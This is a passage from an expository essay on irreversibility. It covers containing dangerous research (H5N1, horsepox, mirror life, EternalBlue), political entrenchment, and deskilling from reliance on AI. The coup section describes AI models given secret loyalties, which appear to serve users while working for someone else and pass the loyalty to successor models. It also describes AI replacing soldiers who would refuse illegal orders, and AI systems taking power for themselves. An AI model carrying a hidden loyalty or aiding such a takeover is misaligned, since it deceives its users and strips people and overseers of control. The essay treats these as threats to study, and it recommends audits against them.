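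In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) called for full publication, and in March the NSABB reviewed revised versions of both papers. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some changes. The majority thought the mutations in Fouchier's paper did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought they did, and that the paper would help someone misuse the research in the near term. The majority also expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, while the minority answered that existing surveillance was too poor to spot such a virus before it spread.

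One of the six, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that the meeting's agenda "was not designed to promote a balanced reconsideration", according to CTV News. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June, about half a year after the board asked for cuts. Fouchier had already made the central idea public when he described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

### A toxin and a poxvirus

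In October 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a baby with botulism. They published their findings without the toxin's genetic sequence because no existing antitoxin seemed to work against it. Other government scientists obtained the strain and made the sequence public a little over a year later. Further tests showed that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an antitoxin already in use could neutralise it.

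This attempt had advantages that the H5N1 plan lacked. Very few people held the information, and the discoverers had said they would release it once a treatment existed. But withholding the sequence made it harder for outsiders to check whether the toxin was new, which probably prolonged the alarm. Since the danger turned out to be smaller than the discoverers feared, the case doesn't show whether the sequence would have stayed secret if someone had made a determined attempt to get it.

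Horsepox, a relative of smallpox, seems to have died out in nature. The Canadian virologist David Evans and his colleagues rebuilt it from commercially made DNA, and Evans told a WHO committee about the work in late 2016. Some biosecurity specialists wanted journals to refuse the paper, since the same approach might help someone recreate smallpox. *Science* and *Nature Communications* turned it down. *PLOS ONE* conducted its own review and published the paper in January 2018, about six months after the press had reported the result.

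The episode shows how little one editor's refusal achieves. The author can submit the paper elsewhere, so it stays secret only if every journal rejects it. In a survey that Holtcamp describes, only 7.7 per cent of the 155 life-science journals that replied, or about 12, had a written policy on papers of this kind.

### Mirror life

After the H5N1 dispute, American policy put more emphasis on reviewing experiments before they began. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, singles out a condition in the 2013 rules for funding H5N1 work, which he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. Researchers had to show that natural evolution could produce the virus they wanted to make. If it couldn't, the experiment would offer little protection against future outbreaks, and the laboratory would be the most likely source of one. Epstein regrets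 that the 2024 version of the policy left this principle out.

A bacterium built from mirror-image molecules would fail that test, since existing life appears very unlikely to evolve into one. In December 2024 a group of scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror life unless new data dispelled their concerns. Several of them had earlier considered it a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Immune systems recognise molecules by shape, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that keep other bacteria in check might not attack it.

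Scientists have tried to prevent the creation of mirror life, which doesn't exist, by asking researchers not to work toward it. So far, researchers have complied. Contributors to Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still had the creation of mirror life as a long-term goal. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) notes that some laboratories have stated the aim of building a mirror cell and that some scientists may pursue it despite the risks.

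Official bodies have mostly backed the scientists. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed their recommendations in September 2025, as *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* reports. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief, *Mirror Life*, which rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. In July the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for any research that creates mirror organisms or brings back an extinct biological agent. If that rule had existed in 2005, the government could not have funded the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus.

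The American rule does not restrict private funding, and there is no binding treaty. Scientists also disagree about how early to stop. Work on single mirror molecules can lead to longer-lasting drugs, and *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from JCVI, an American genetics institute involved in the warning, recommends that it continue. Yet some of the same skills would help someone build the whole organism. Contributors to The Straits Times suggest increasing scrutiny in stages as research gets closer to a self-replicating cell, which seems more workable than requiring everyone to agree on a single limit in advance.

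Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, apply three tests that they devised for experiments on dangerous viruses. They ask whether the work solves a problem that seriously threatens humanity, whether suitable experts have assessed it, and whether anyone can reduce its risks. Mirror organisms meet only the second test. They fail the first because safer methods could make the useful molecules, and the third because the most secure kind of laboratory would be impractical for making them in bulk. The two microbiologists, both founding members of the NSABB, also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist unnoticed, since biologists have never grown most of the world's microbes. In that case, nature might be able to cope with them, but they stress that they have no evidence for this.

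Kalra and colleagues reject secrecy as a means of control, because the materials and skills are spread around the world and a secret programme would give rivals a reason to start their own. They want scientists in competing countries, especially China and the United States, to share what they know about the risks. I think openness is the better choice here, because the warning works only if everybody who could build the organism has heard it and believes it, although openness might also teach a reckless group something useful.

 

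It is uncertain how long the restraint must last. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that mirror life could be ten to thirty years away. Progress in related fields could shorten that. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations, though it was neither mirrored nor fully alive.

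### Biological data for training AI

Some AI models learn from genetic sequences much as language models learn from text, and a few developers have begun to leave dangerous sequences out of the training data. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data for its genome model Evo 2, released in February 2025. Later that year, Black and colleagues trained the published model further on already public sequences from viruses that infect people, and it recovered some of the missing ability.

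A proposal in *Science* in February 2026 focuses on data that laboratories have not yet released. It would sort biological data into levels modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open, and the tightest controls would cover results that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. This is sensible because laboratories can still control who sees future measurements, whereas the 1918 sequence is already public and cannot be recalled. However, vaccine researchers want the same measurements, and the scheme would again need somebody to decide who may have them. Nobody would take on that job in 2012.

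American policy doesn't yet impose such limits. The July 2026 rules don't cover purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern. The rules apply once a researcher proposes to make the agent. They also set up a group to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that they don't call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects.

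### Codes that governments wanted to keep

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. *Public-key cryptography* removes that need by using two keys, one that anybody can use to lock a message and another that only the recipient can use to unlock it. James Ellis of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ had the idea by 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ classified both the idea and the method.

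The idea stayed secret for about six years. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published it in the United States, and the next year three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method as Cocks. None of them had learned it from GCHQ, which did not admit its own discovery until 1997, so better security at GCHQ would not have kept the idea secret any longer.

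The US government tried to stop strong encryption from leaving the country by classing encryption software as a munition, which meant exporting it required a licence. After copies of Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP spread abroad in 1991, prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and then dropped the case. His supporters meanwhile printed the program's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

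The controls still affected companies that wanted to sell their products abroad legally, and many of them exported weakened versions with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and a computer trying a billion per second could test them all in under 20 minutes. The government relaxed most of the rules in 2000, under pressure from business and free speech court cases. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened keys, and that an attacker could make some modern browsers use them. The policy had failed to contain the knowledge, and the flaw it created was still there fifteen years after most of the rules were relaxed.

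### DVDs, a plastic gun and a stolen exploit

Film studios sold DVDs with a scrambling system meant to prevent copying. In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two people he knew only online released DeCSS, a program that unscrambled them. The industry sued websites in California and New York within about three months and won orders against some of them. Opponents responded by printing the code on T-shirts and turning it into a poem. The industry's lawyers mistakenly put the code in a public court file and had to ask the judge to seal it. In 2004 a California appeals court found that the code had spread too widely to count as a trade secret. The scrambling had kept DVDs hard to copy for roughly three years, and the lawsuits barely extended that period.

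In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed posted files for a 3D-printable plastic handgun. Within days the State Department told it to take them down, citing the same export law that had covered encryption. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and other sites still hosted them. Years of litigation followed over whether the group could repost them, though by then the dispute mattered more for the principle than for limiting access to the files.

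The gun fired a single shot and was liable to break, so few people found it useful. Hobbyists kept working on the idea, however, and rebels in Myanmar have since fought with a much better design that circulates online. The gun's poor quality limited the effect of the first files only until hobbyists gradually improved the design, which they did without any further leak.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly kept EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers, secret for about five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, apparently after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May criminals used the tool in the WannaCry malware, which disabled more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The NotPetya malware,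 which wrecked Maersk's network in June, also used EternalBlue.

Anyone can still download EternalBlue, but it does nothing to a patched computer. The harm it could do therefore fell quickly, but it can still affect some hospitals and factories that run old machines they can't easily update. Even patched computers were vulnerable to NotPetya, which stole passwords from unpatched computers on the same network and used them to get in.

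### The cases compared

| What people tried to contain | Who tried | How long it held | What ended it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza sequence and method (2005) | US health department, by asking for a review | Days | The NSABB supported publication | Disclosed but limited by skill or material |
| Study of toxin in milk (2005) | US health department | Weeks | The journal declined the request | Disclosed but limited by skill or material |
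| H5N1 details (2011–12) | NSABB and two journals | About half a year | No workable system for sharing the details | Delayed, then limited by skill or material |
| Botulinum toxin sequence (2013) | Its discoverers | A little over a year | Other scientists released it | Delayed |
| Horsepox method (2016–18) | Critics and two journals | About a year | A third journal accepted it | Delayed, then limited by skill or material |
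| Mirror life (from 2024) | Scientists, then governments | Still holding | – | Never disclosed, since nobody has made it |
| Virus data for AI (from 2025) | Some developers and researchers | Depends on the data | Older sequences were already public | Older data disclosed but limited by skill or material |
| Public-key cryptography (1970) | GCHQ | About six years | Independent discovery | Delayed, then freely used |
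| Strong encryption (to 2000) | US government | Briefly for the knowledge, years for products | Copying, business pressure and lawsuits | Disclosed and freely used |
| DeCSS (1999) | Film industry | Not at all after release | Copying | Disclosed and freely used |
| Printable gun (2013) | US State Department | Days at most | Copying | Disclosed but limited by material at first; later designs freely used |
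| EternalBlue (to 2017) | NSA | About five years | Theft and publication | Disclosed and freely used until people installed patches |

The biological findings were mostly unusable without the right skills or materials, while anyone with a computer could use the software at once. Microsoft could make EternalBlue useless with a patch, but the film studios couldn't do the same to DeCSS because they couldn't change the discs and players people already owned.

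### The secrets that nobody hears about

Every entry in the table has been disclosed except mirror life, which doesn't exist. Other secrets may have held, but the table would omit them because historians don't know about them. GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography appears only because the agency chose to announce it. If it had stayed silent, histories of the field would begin in 1976.

This *selection bias*, in which the cases people can see differ systematically from the ones they can't, could be very large. If 20 of 100 secrets leak, and the public eventually hears of all 20 but only two of the 80 that held, it will see 20 failures in 22 cases and put the failure rate at 91 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. A real example is the US government's power to order inventors not to disclose what is in their patent applications. More than 5,000 such orders have been in force in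 recent years. Outsiders know how many there are but not what most of them cover, or how many would have mattered.

Journalists and scholars also prefer to write about disputes, so a person who knew only the H5N1 case would expect reviewers to find far more trouble than they do. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* calls H5N1 exceptional, and ordinary reviews support this. Holtcamp describes one team that read 3,444 progress reports from government-funded research and flagged 2.9 per cent of them, about 100, as possibly open to misuse. Another team looked at 734 research registrations, flagged 1.6 per cent for closer study, and decided that none of those could readily be used to cause public harm.

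The bias can also run the other way, because a state that used a published paper in a weapons programme would not announce it. The lack of known misuse is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The table supports the narrower conclusion that nobody in these cases made a finding secret again once it had reached the public.

### From a paper to a weapon

The disclosures in biology were not followed by attacks, which suggests that published findings do not easily lead to weapons. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley offers an explanation in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), for which she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied the records of several state and terrorist programmes. Most of the programmes took longer, cost more and achieved less than their sponsors expected, even when money and published science were plentiful.

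Living organisms are sensitive to how people handle them, so work on biological weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that such knowledge usually belongs to a team, whose members have to stay together, talk freely and learn from one another's mistakes. Secrecy hinders a weapons programme because its leaders split people into groups that are not allowed to share information.

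The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it failed to turn anthrax and botulinum toxin into weapons. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five Americans, was a government researcher with long experience of anthrax rather than an outsider relying on published papers. He died before any trial. The Rajneeshee cult made 751 people in Oregon ill in 1984 by putting salmonella on salad bars, which required no recent science.

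These cases are few, and people who spent their careers on difficult work have some reason to stress how difficult it was. The horsepox experiment is also evidence against the argument, because the WHO committee that heard from Evans concluded that the work had not required exceptional knowledge or skill, or much money or time. Evans ran an experienced poxvirus laboratory, so work that seemed routine to his team might have been too hard for beginners. But companies now sell services that replace some skills that once took years to learn, and that trend predates AI chatbots.

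### Whether AI weakens the barrier

AI may weaken it because a reader can ask a model, but not a paper, why an experiment failed. The model can suggest causes, examine a photograph and propose what to try next, which is part of the help an experienced colleague provides. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) measures this kind of knowledge with questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, and OpenAI's model o3 scored 44 per cent.

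AI might also ease the organisational problem that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. If a model can replace several specialists, a plot needs fewer people, and a smaller group can more easily keep a secret while sharing what it learns. According to The Straits Times, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that a model more powerful than today's could greatly shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium.

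Answering a question about a procedure is different from carrying it out. A model learns largely from what people have written down, which leaves out most tacit knowledge. A beginner may be unable to tell a good answer from a confidently stated mistake, or may describe the problem too badly for any adviser to help. Advice also doesn't supply a virus sample or a working laboratory. A 2026 laboratory trial has begun to measure how much AI helps novices with the practical work.

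Much of the disagreement is about whether one step is far harder than the rest. Suppose a project has ten independent steps and a novice has a 70 per cent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all ten is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. If AI modestly raises the chance at every step, to 85 per cent, the overall chance rises about sevenfold, to 20 per cent. But if one step depends on something AI can't provide and stays at 5 per cent, the overall chance can't exceed 5 per cent, even if AI makes success at the other nine certain.

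Past failures can't settle which of these pictures is right, because the people who failed had no such help, but they do show what would be at stake if the first is right. Several findings in the table are already public and have done little harm because few people have the skill to use them. Better AI advice could remove that protection from all of them at once, without a new leak or a journal's decision to publish. Controls on material would still work. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request, and contributors to The Straits Times want the rules on mirror life to include such checks.

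## Political irreversibility: how power and rules become hard to change

Unlike a leaked file, which can last without anyone's help, a government lasts only while enough people obey it. If every soldier, clerk and taxpayer stopped cooperating at once, it would quickly collapse. But people rarely stop together, because each would be taking a large risk without knowing whether the others would follow, and most have arranged their lives around the existing government.

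*Entrenchment* occurs when a rule, an office or a holder of power becomes much harder to change than it was to establish. *Lock-in* is entrenchment so strong that change is unlikely for a very long time.

### Why turning back gets more expensive

Political scientist Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) illustrates one source of entrenchment with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Each red draw makes the next red draw more likely. The share of each colour eventually settles at a level that depends heavily on luck in the first few draws. Adding ten black balls at the start would raise the share of black from 50 per cent to 92 per cent. If the urn already held 80 red balls and 20 black, the same ten would raise it only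 from 20 per cent to 27 per cent.

Pierson says that such a process has *increasing returns*, because each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more worthwhile. He borrows four causes from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied competing technologies. A public pension illustrates all four. The government pays heavily to set up an agency to run it, and would have to pay again to replace it. Officials get better at running the scheme. Employers design their own schemes to fit around it. Workers save less because they expect a pension, so by sixty they can't afford to lose a scheme they could have done without in its first year.

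Pierson thinks these effects are often stronger in politics than in business. A company that makes a bad product loses customers to its rivals, but a badly designed ministry usually has no rival. Politicians who begin a costly reform may also leave office before its benefits arrive. In 1981 Ronald Reagan's budget director reportedly declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010", meaning the long-term shortfall in pensions. People in office can also use their authority to gain more, so a party that narrowly wins an election may rewrite the rules to make the next one easier to win.

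Increasing returns make change difficult but not impossible. Pierson concedes that a government can sometimes order everybody to switch at once, as Britain's did with metric units, though he regards this as an easy case. He also cites Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 10 were still above that size a century or more after their founding, and the other 30 had shrunk below it or disappeared.

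### Rules that raise the cost of their own repeal

People can also entrench a policy on purpose. In *Entrenchment*, the sociologist Paul Starr (2019) examines how people try to make changes that their opponents will find difficult to undo. In *Democracy's Long Game*, an interview with Paul DiMaggio, Starr calls this "strategic entrenchment" and says that it makes changes hard to reverse, though not permanent.

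The usual way to make a policy hard to change is to put it in a constitution. In the United States, 38 of the 50 states must ratify an amendment, so any thirteen can block one. The thirteen least populous states together have less than 5 per cent of the population, yet they could keep a policy in the Constitution even if all the other states wanted to remove it. A legislature can also hand future decisions to an unelected body such as a court or a central bank, a method Alan Wolfe mentions in *The Eternal Power Elite* (2019), his review of Starr's book.

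Pierson, following the political scientist Terry Moe, argues that politicians give away their own powers like this because they expect their opponents to win eventually. An agency that neither side can control is better for its founders than one that their opponents will soon run.

Even constitutional rules can change quickly when public opinion does. The amendment that banned alcohol in the United States took effect in 1920, and another amendment repealed it in 1933. Slavery lasted far longer because so much money depended on it. Starr notes that in 1860 Americans had more invested in slaves than in all the country's railroads and manufacturing. Abolishing it took a civil war that killed roughly 700,000 people, and those deaths are irreversible in principle. Saint-Paul (2022), in his review of Starr's book, observes that entrenched policies can persist until the balance of power has shifted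 so far that the tension ends in violence. Reversing a political harm may therefore require irreversible physical harm.

Starr uses "entrenchment" as a neutral term. Entrenchment can protect the rule of law or a pension as well as an aristocracy, and many safeguards against dictatorship are entrenched rules. Whether an entrenched arrangement is harmful depends on what it does to people and whether they would change it if they could.

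### Removing the people who could reverse a decision

A constitution depends on people to enforce it, so a ruler who controls those people can ignore it without changing the text. Starr and DiMaggio discuss this kind of takeover as "constitutional capture". Four groups are usually obstacles to it. Judges can declare an order illegal, voters can replace the person who gave it, officials can decline to carry it out, and soldiers can refuse to use force against anyone who resists.

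Venezuela shows how losing one of these groups weakens the others. In 2004 President Hugo Chávez's allies enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with supporters. In 2015 the opposition won two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, which should have given it great power over Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro. The court suspended several of the new legislators and then annulled one law after another. Nobody who could enforce the election result was willing to, and Maduro stayed in office for years afterwards.

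South Korea's institutions held up in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some legislators climbed over fences to get inside, and within hours the 190 present voted to end martial law. A special forces commander later testified that he had disobeyed an order from Yoon to drag the legislators out. Yoon denied giving the order. The Constitutional Court upheld Yoon's impeachment and removed him from office four months later. If the troops had cleared the building, the legislators might not have been able to end martial law or impeach him.

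### Coups that need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove the protection against coups that reluctant soldiers and officials provide, as in the earlier example of a head of state who cancels an election.

They describe three ways this could give a small group power. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. Somebody inside an AI company could give its models a *secret loyalty*, so that they appear to serve their users while working for someone else. Such models might also pass the loyalty on to later models they helped build. Or a few people could have sole access to systems that surpass human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and use them before anyone else had a comparable defence.

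The argument requires AI systems, including robots and weapons, to replace the particular people whose refusal would stop a coup. Replacing 90 per cent of an army may not be enough if the other 10 per cent guard the president. The argument also requires that the systems obey the leader's orders, even illegal ones, and that nobody else has equally capable systems or can switch these off. Finally, the people who would lose power must fail to prevent the change while they still have it.

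That last condition could be met gradually. A government can't automate an army overnight, and a legislature would normally have to pay for it, but each purchase could look sensible on its own, especially if a rival country were automating its army too. A secret loyalty would give the legislature even less warning. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers audit their models for such loyalties and that governments avoid giving any one person control of military AI systems.

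The condition about obedience raises a different problem because the leader of an AI-enabled coup would have to trust AI systems with enough power to take over for themselves, as a commenter on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* points out. Most people would oppose the coup, so the leader could not easily use them to keep the systems in check. This is a good reason for an ambitious politician to hesitate, but everyone else would lose their say whether the leader or the AI systems ended up in control.

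### Keeping the same goals

A ruler who seizes power still has to hold it, and eventually someone else has to take over. In *AGI and Lock-in*, which the research organisation Forethought dates to October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can.

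Institutions change their goals partly because their members die and the replacements think differently, and partly because founding documents don't cover situations the founders never imagined. An institution staffed by AGI could keep exact digital copies of systems that understood what the founders wanted, consult those copies when something new came up, and reload an earlier version of any system whose goals had drifted.

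Digital storage makes it easy to preserve a file by keeping several copies. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption in any year. An institution with a single copy would probably lose the file within a century. If it keeps five copies, compares them every year and repairs them by majority vote, it loses the original only if at least three are corrupted in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is about one in 100,000 each year. With nine copies, it is about one in 80 million.

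The weak assumption is again that the copies fail independently. Identical AI systems would share any mistake in their original goals and any flaw that an attacker could exploit, so comparing the copies would not reveal it. If there were a one in 1,000 chance each year that some shared flaw brought down the institution, adding a hundred more copies would make almost no difference to its overall risk of collapse.

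Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument also requires AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their builders intended, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The institution must also be able to defeat every rival, and they consider one that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and have equipped to defend itself. They conclude that such lock-in would be technologically feasible, which is a weaker claim than saying it is likely. An institution could use the same methods to preserve a tyrant's goals or to protect a liberal constitution.

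### How long regimes have lasted

In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz introduced data on 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They count a regime as ending when the group in power loses control, so a new leader from the same group does not end it. Military regimes have typically lasted less than ten years, and dominant-party regimes more than twenty.

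If a regime has the same chance p of ending each year, its chance of lasting another n years is (1 − p)^n, and its median remaining life is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − p) years. These formulas make the effect of small differences in stability easier to see.

| Chance of ending each year | Median remaining life | Chance of lasting another 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 0.6% |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% |
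| 0.1% | About 690 years | 90% |

A regime with a 5 per cent chance of ending each year lasts 20 years on average, which is within the range that Geddes and her colleagues observed. For a regime to have even odds of lasting a million years, that yearly chance would have to fall below one in a million.

About half of the regime changes in the data replaced one autocracy with another. If only half of all endings lead to democracy, a population whose regime has a 5 per cent chance of ending each year has about a 2.5 per cent annual chance of regaining its vote, and the median wait doubles to 27 years.

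Democracies that have only begun to decline recover more often. In *When autocratization is reversed*, Marina Nord and colleagues at V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that measures democracy worldwide, identified 102 "U-turns" between 1900 and 2023. In a U-turn, a country's decline is closely followed by recovery. About half of all declines became U-turns, and in the last thirty years of the data the share was 73 per cent. Nine in ten U-turns restored the earlier level of democracy or improved on it.

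These figures are encouraging, but many of the declines stopped well short of dictatorship, while courts and elections could still help reverse them. Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr (2025) argue in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that most recent recoveries did not last. V-Dem's own *Democracy Report 2025* is less encouraging than the study of U-turns. It counted 45 countries that were becoming more autocratic at the end of 2024. Of the 27 that had been democracies when their decline began, only nine still were. It is too early to tell whether any of the other eighteen will recover.

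### Whether the old ways out would stay open

Critics of the lock-in argument can point to these reversals. Rulers have often planned for permanence, and the Nazis spoke of a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted twelve years. No government has run on AI, so the claim that one could last indefinitely is speculative. Defenders reply that past regimes fell because insiders defected or leaders died, and that AI could prevent both.

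In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders defected and removed 205 of them, or 68 per cent, in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassination 20 and foreign intervention 16.

As a rough calculation, suppose a regime has a 5 per cent chance of ending each year, divided among causes in Svolik's proportions. If AI prevented every coup and changed nothing else, the annual chance would fall to 1.6 per cent and the median remaining life would rise from 13.5 years to 43. If AI also prevented every uprising and made public pressure useless, the chance would be about 0.6 per cent and the median about 115 years. These figures are only illustrative, because Svolik counted leaders, not regimes, and preventing one method of removal may lead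 people to try another. They still suggest that to last a thousand years, a regime would have to be safe from foreign governments as well as in control of its own population.

The claim about succession is weaker. *When Dictators Die* (Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, 2016) studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014. The regime survived the death in 92 per cent of cases, so an ageless AI administrator would remove a danger that most regimes already survive. But a regime can survive while its goals change. The Chinese Communist Party kept power after Mao Zedong died in 1976, and within a decade his successors had broken up the collective farms he had created. *AGI and Lock-in* is about how AGI could prevent this sort of change, which does not show up in data on how long regimes last.

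The historical objection is therefore strong against predictions of lock-in for millions of years, because they depend on loyal machines, reliable AI and the defeat of every rival. It is much weaker against the possibility of a century-long dictatorship, which would require AI to block only the ways people have most often escaped dictatorship. By the end of that century, no one who had voted before it began would still be alive.

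How soon any of this could happen depends partly on whose cooperation a ruler still needs. A ruler with automated police would still need technicians to repair the machines and foreign manufacturers to supply their chips for some time, and either group could refuse. Opponents might also have capable AI systems. But over time the ruler could train loyal technicians and stockpile chips, and officials replaced by AI could forget how to run a ministry without it.

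## Dependence on AI systems and the loss of alternatives

Officials can lose the ability to run a ministry even if no ruler intends this. Suppose a benefits office employs 400 caseworkers, who read people's claims and decide what to pay. It buys an AI system that decides most claims faster and more accurately than they do. The office dismisses nobody, but it stops hiring, and about a tenth of the remaining caseworkers leave each year. After seven years fewer than half are left, and they mostly approve what the system proposes. By then the office has closed its paper archive, and the tax authority and the housing department have connected their own software to the system's decisions, so switching it off would stop their work too.

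*Dependence* is reliance on a system after losing the skills, staff or equipment needed to do without it. An office that uses AI for every claim isn't dependent if it could quickly hand the work back to its caseworkers. The dependence of the office in the example is a form of political irreversibility. The minister can legally cancel the contract and may want to, but no longer has any other way to pay claimants. Unlike in a coup, nobody intended this result, and each step looked reasonable at the time.

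The junior software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) now consult AI before documentation, online forums or colleagues, which is an early step toward dependence. In 12 of the 13 accounts, they had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose, though they still asked about business rules and the design of the whole system. They could easily go back to the documentation and their colleagues, since both are still there. A forum could be lost more easily, because it is useful only while enough people visit it to answer questions.

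Dependence can start before the AI system works. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. Medical students who expect AI to read X-rays within ten years may choose other specialities, and the resulting shortage of radiologists would give hospitals a stronger reason to buy the AI.

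### Collingridge's dilemma

The benefits office could have cancelled its contract cheaply in the first year, but it had no evidence of harm then. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

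Waiting for better evidence doesn't solve the problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects become evident only once people use a technology widely and build it into social and economic life. This widespread use also makes the technology hard to remove. If an AI benefits system wrongly refuses people with a rare disability, researchers may need years of decisions to notice, and during those years the caseworkers who could do the work without it leave.

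Genus and Stirling list several of Collingridge's proposals for keeping control of a technology, including preserving other technical options, managing entrenchment and making the technology's performance less sensitive to error. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. The benefits office could apply this advice by having caseworkers decide a random 5 per cent of claims without AI. This would cost money, but it would keep some caseworkers in practice and provide a comparison that might reveal the system's mistakes early.

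*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about knowledge seems too strong, because people can learn from similar earlier decisions. Even without long experience of an AI system, a benefits office can suspect that caseworkers who stop deciding claims will get worse at it, though it is harder to say how much worse or how soon.

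### Measured skill loss

The best-known study of whether doctors who have used AI get worse without it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published it in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on this question.

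The researchers examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for detecting growths. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). That is equivalent to finding adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 105).

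Romańczyk told Fortune (Rogelberg, 2025) that the result surprised him, and he suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. The study can't establish this because it didn't randomly assign patients or doctors. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, for example if doctors reserved the AI for people at higher risk. Detection remained lower after researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex, but a seasonal change or an earlier trend could still explain some of the decline. The study also covered only one AI system, according to The Decoder.

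A Norwegian trial gave doctors AI and then took it away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and measured how often they found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
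| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept part of their improvement, but almost all of what they kept disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences among patients and among doctors. AI helped these doctors while they used it, but they learned little from it.

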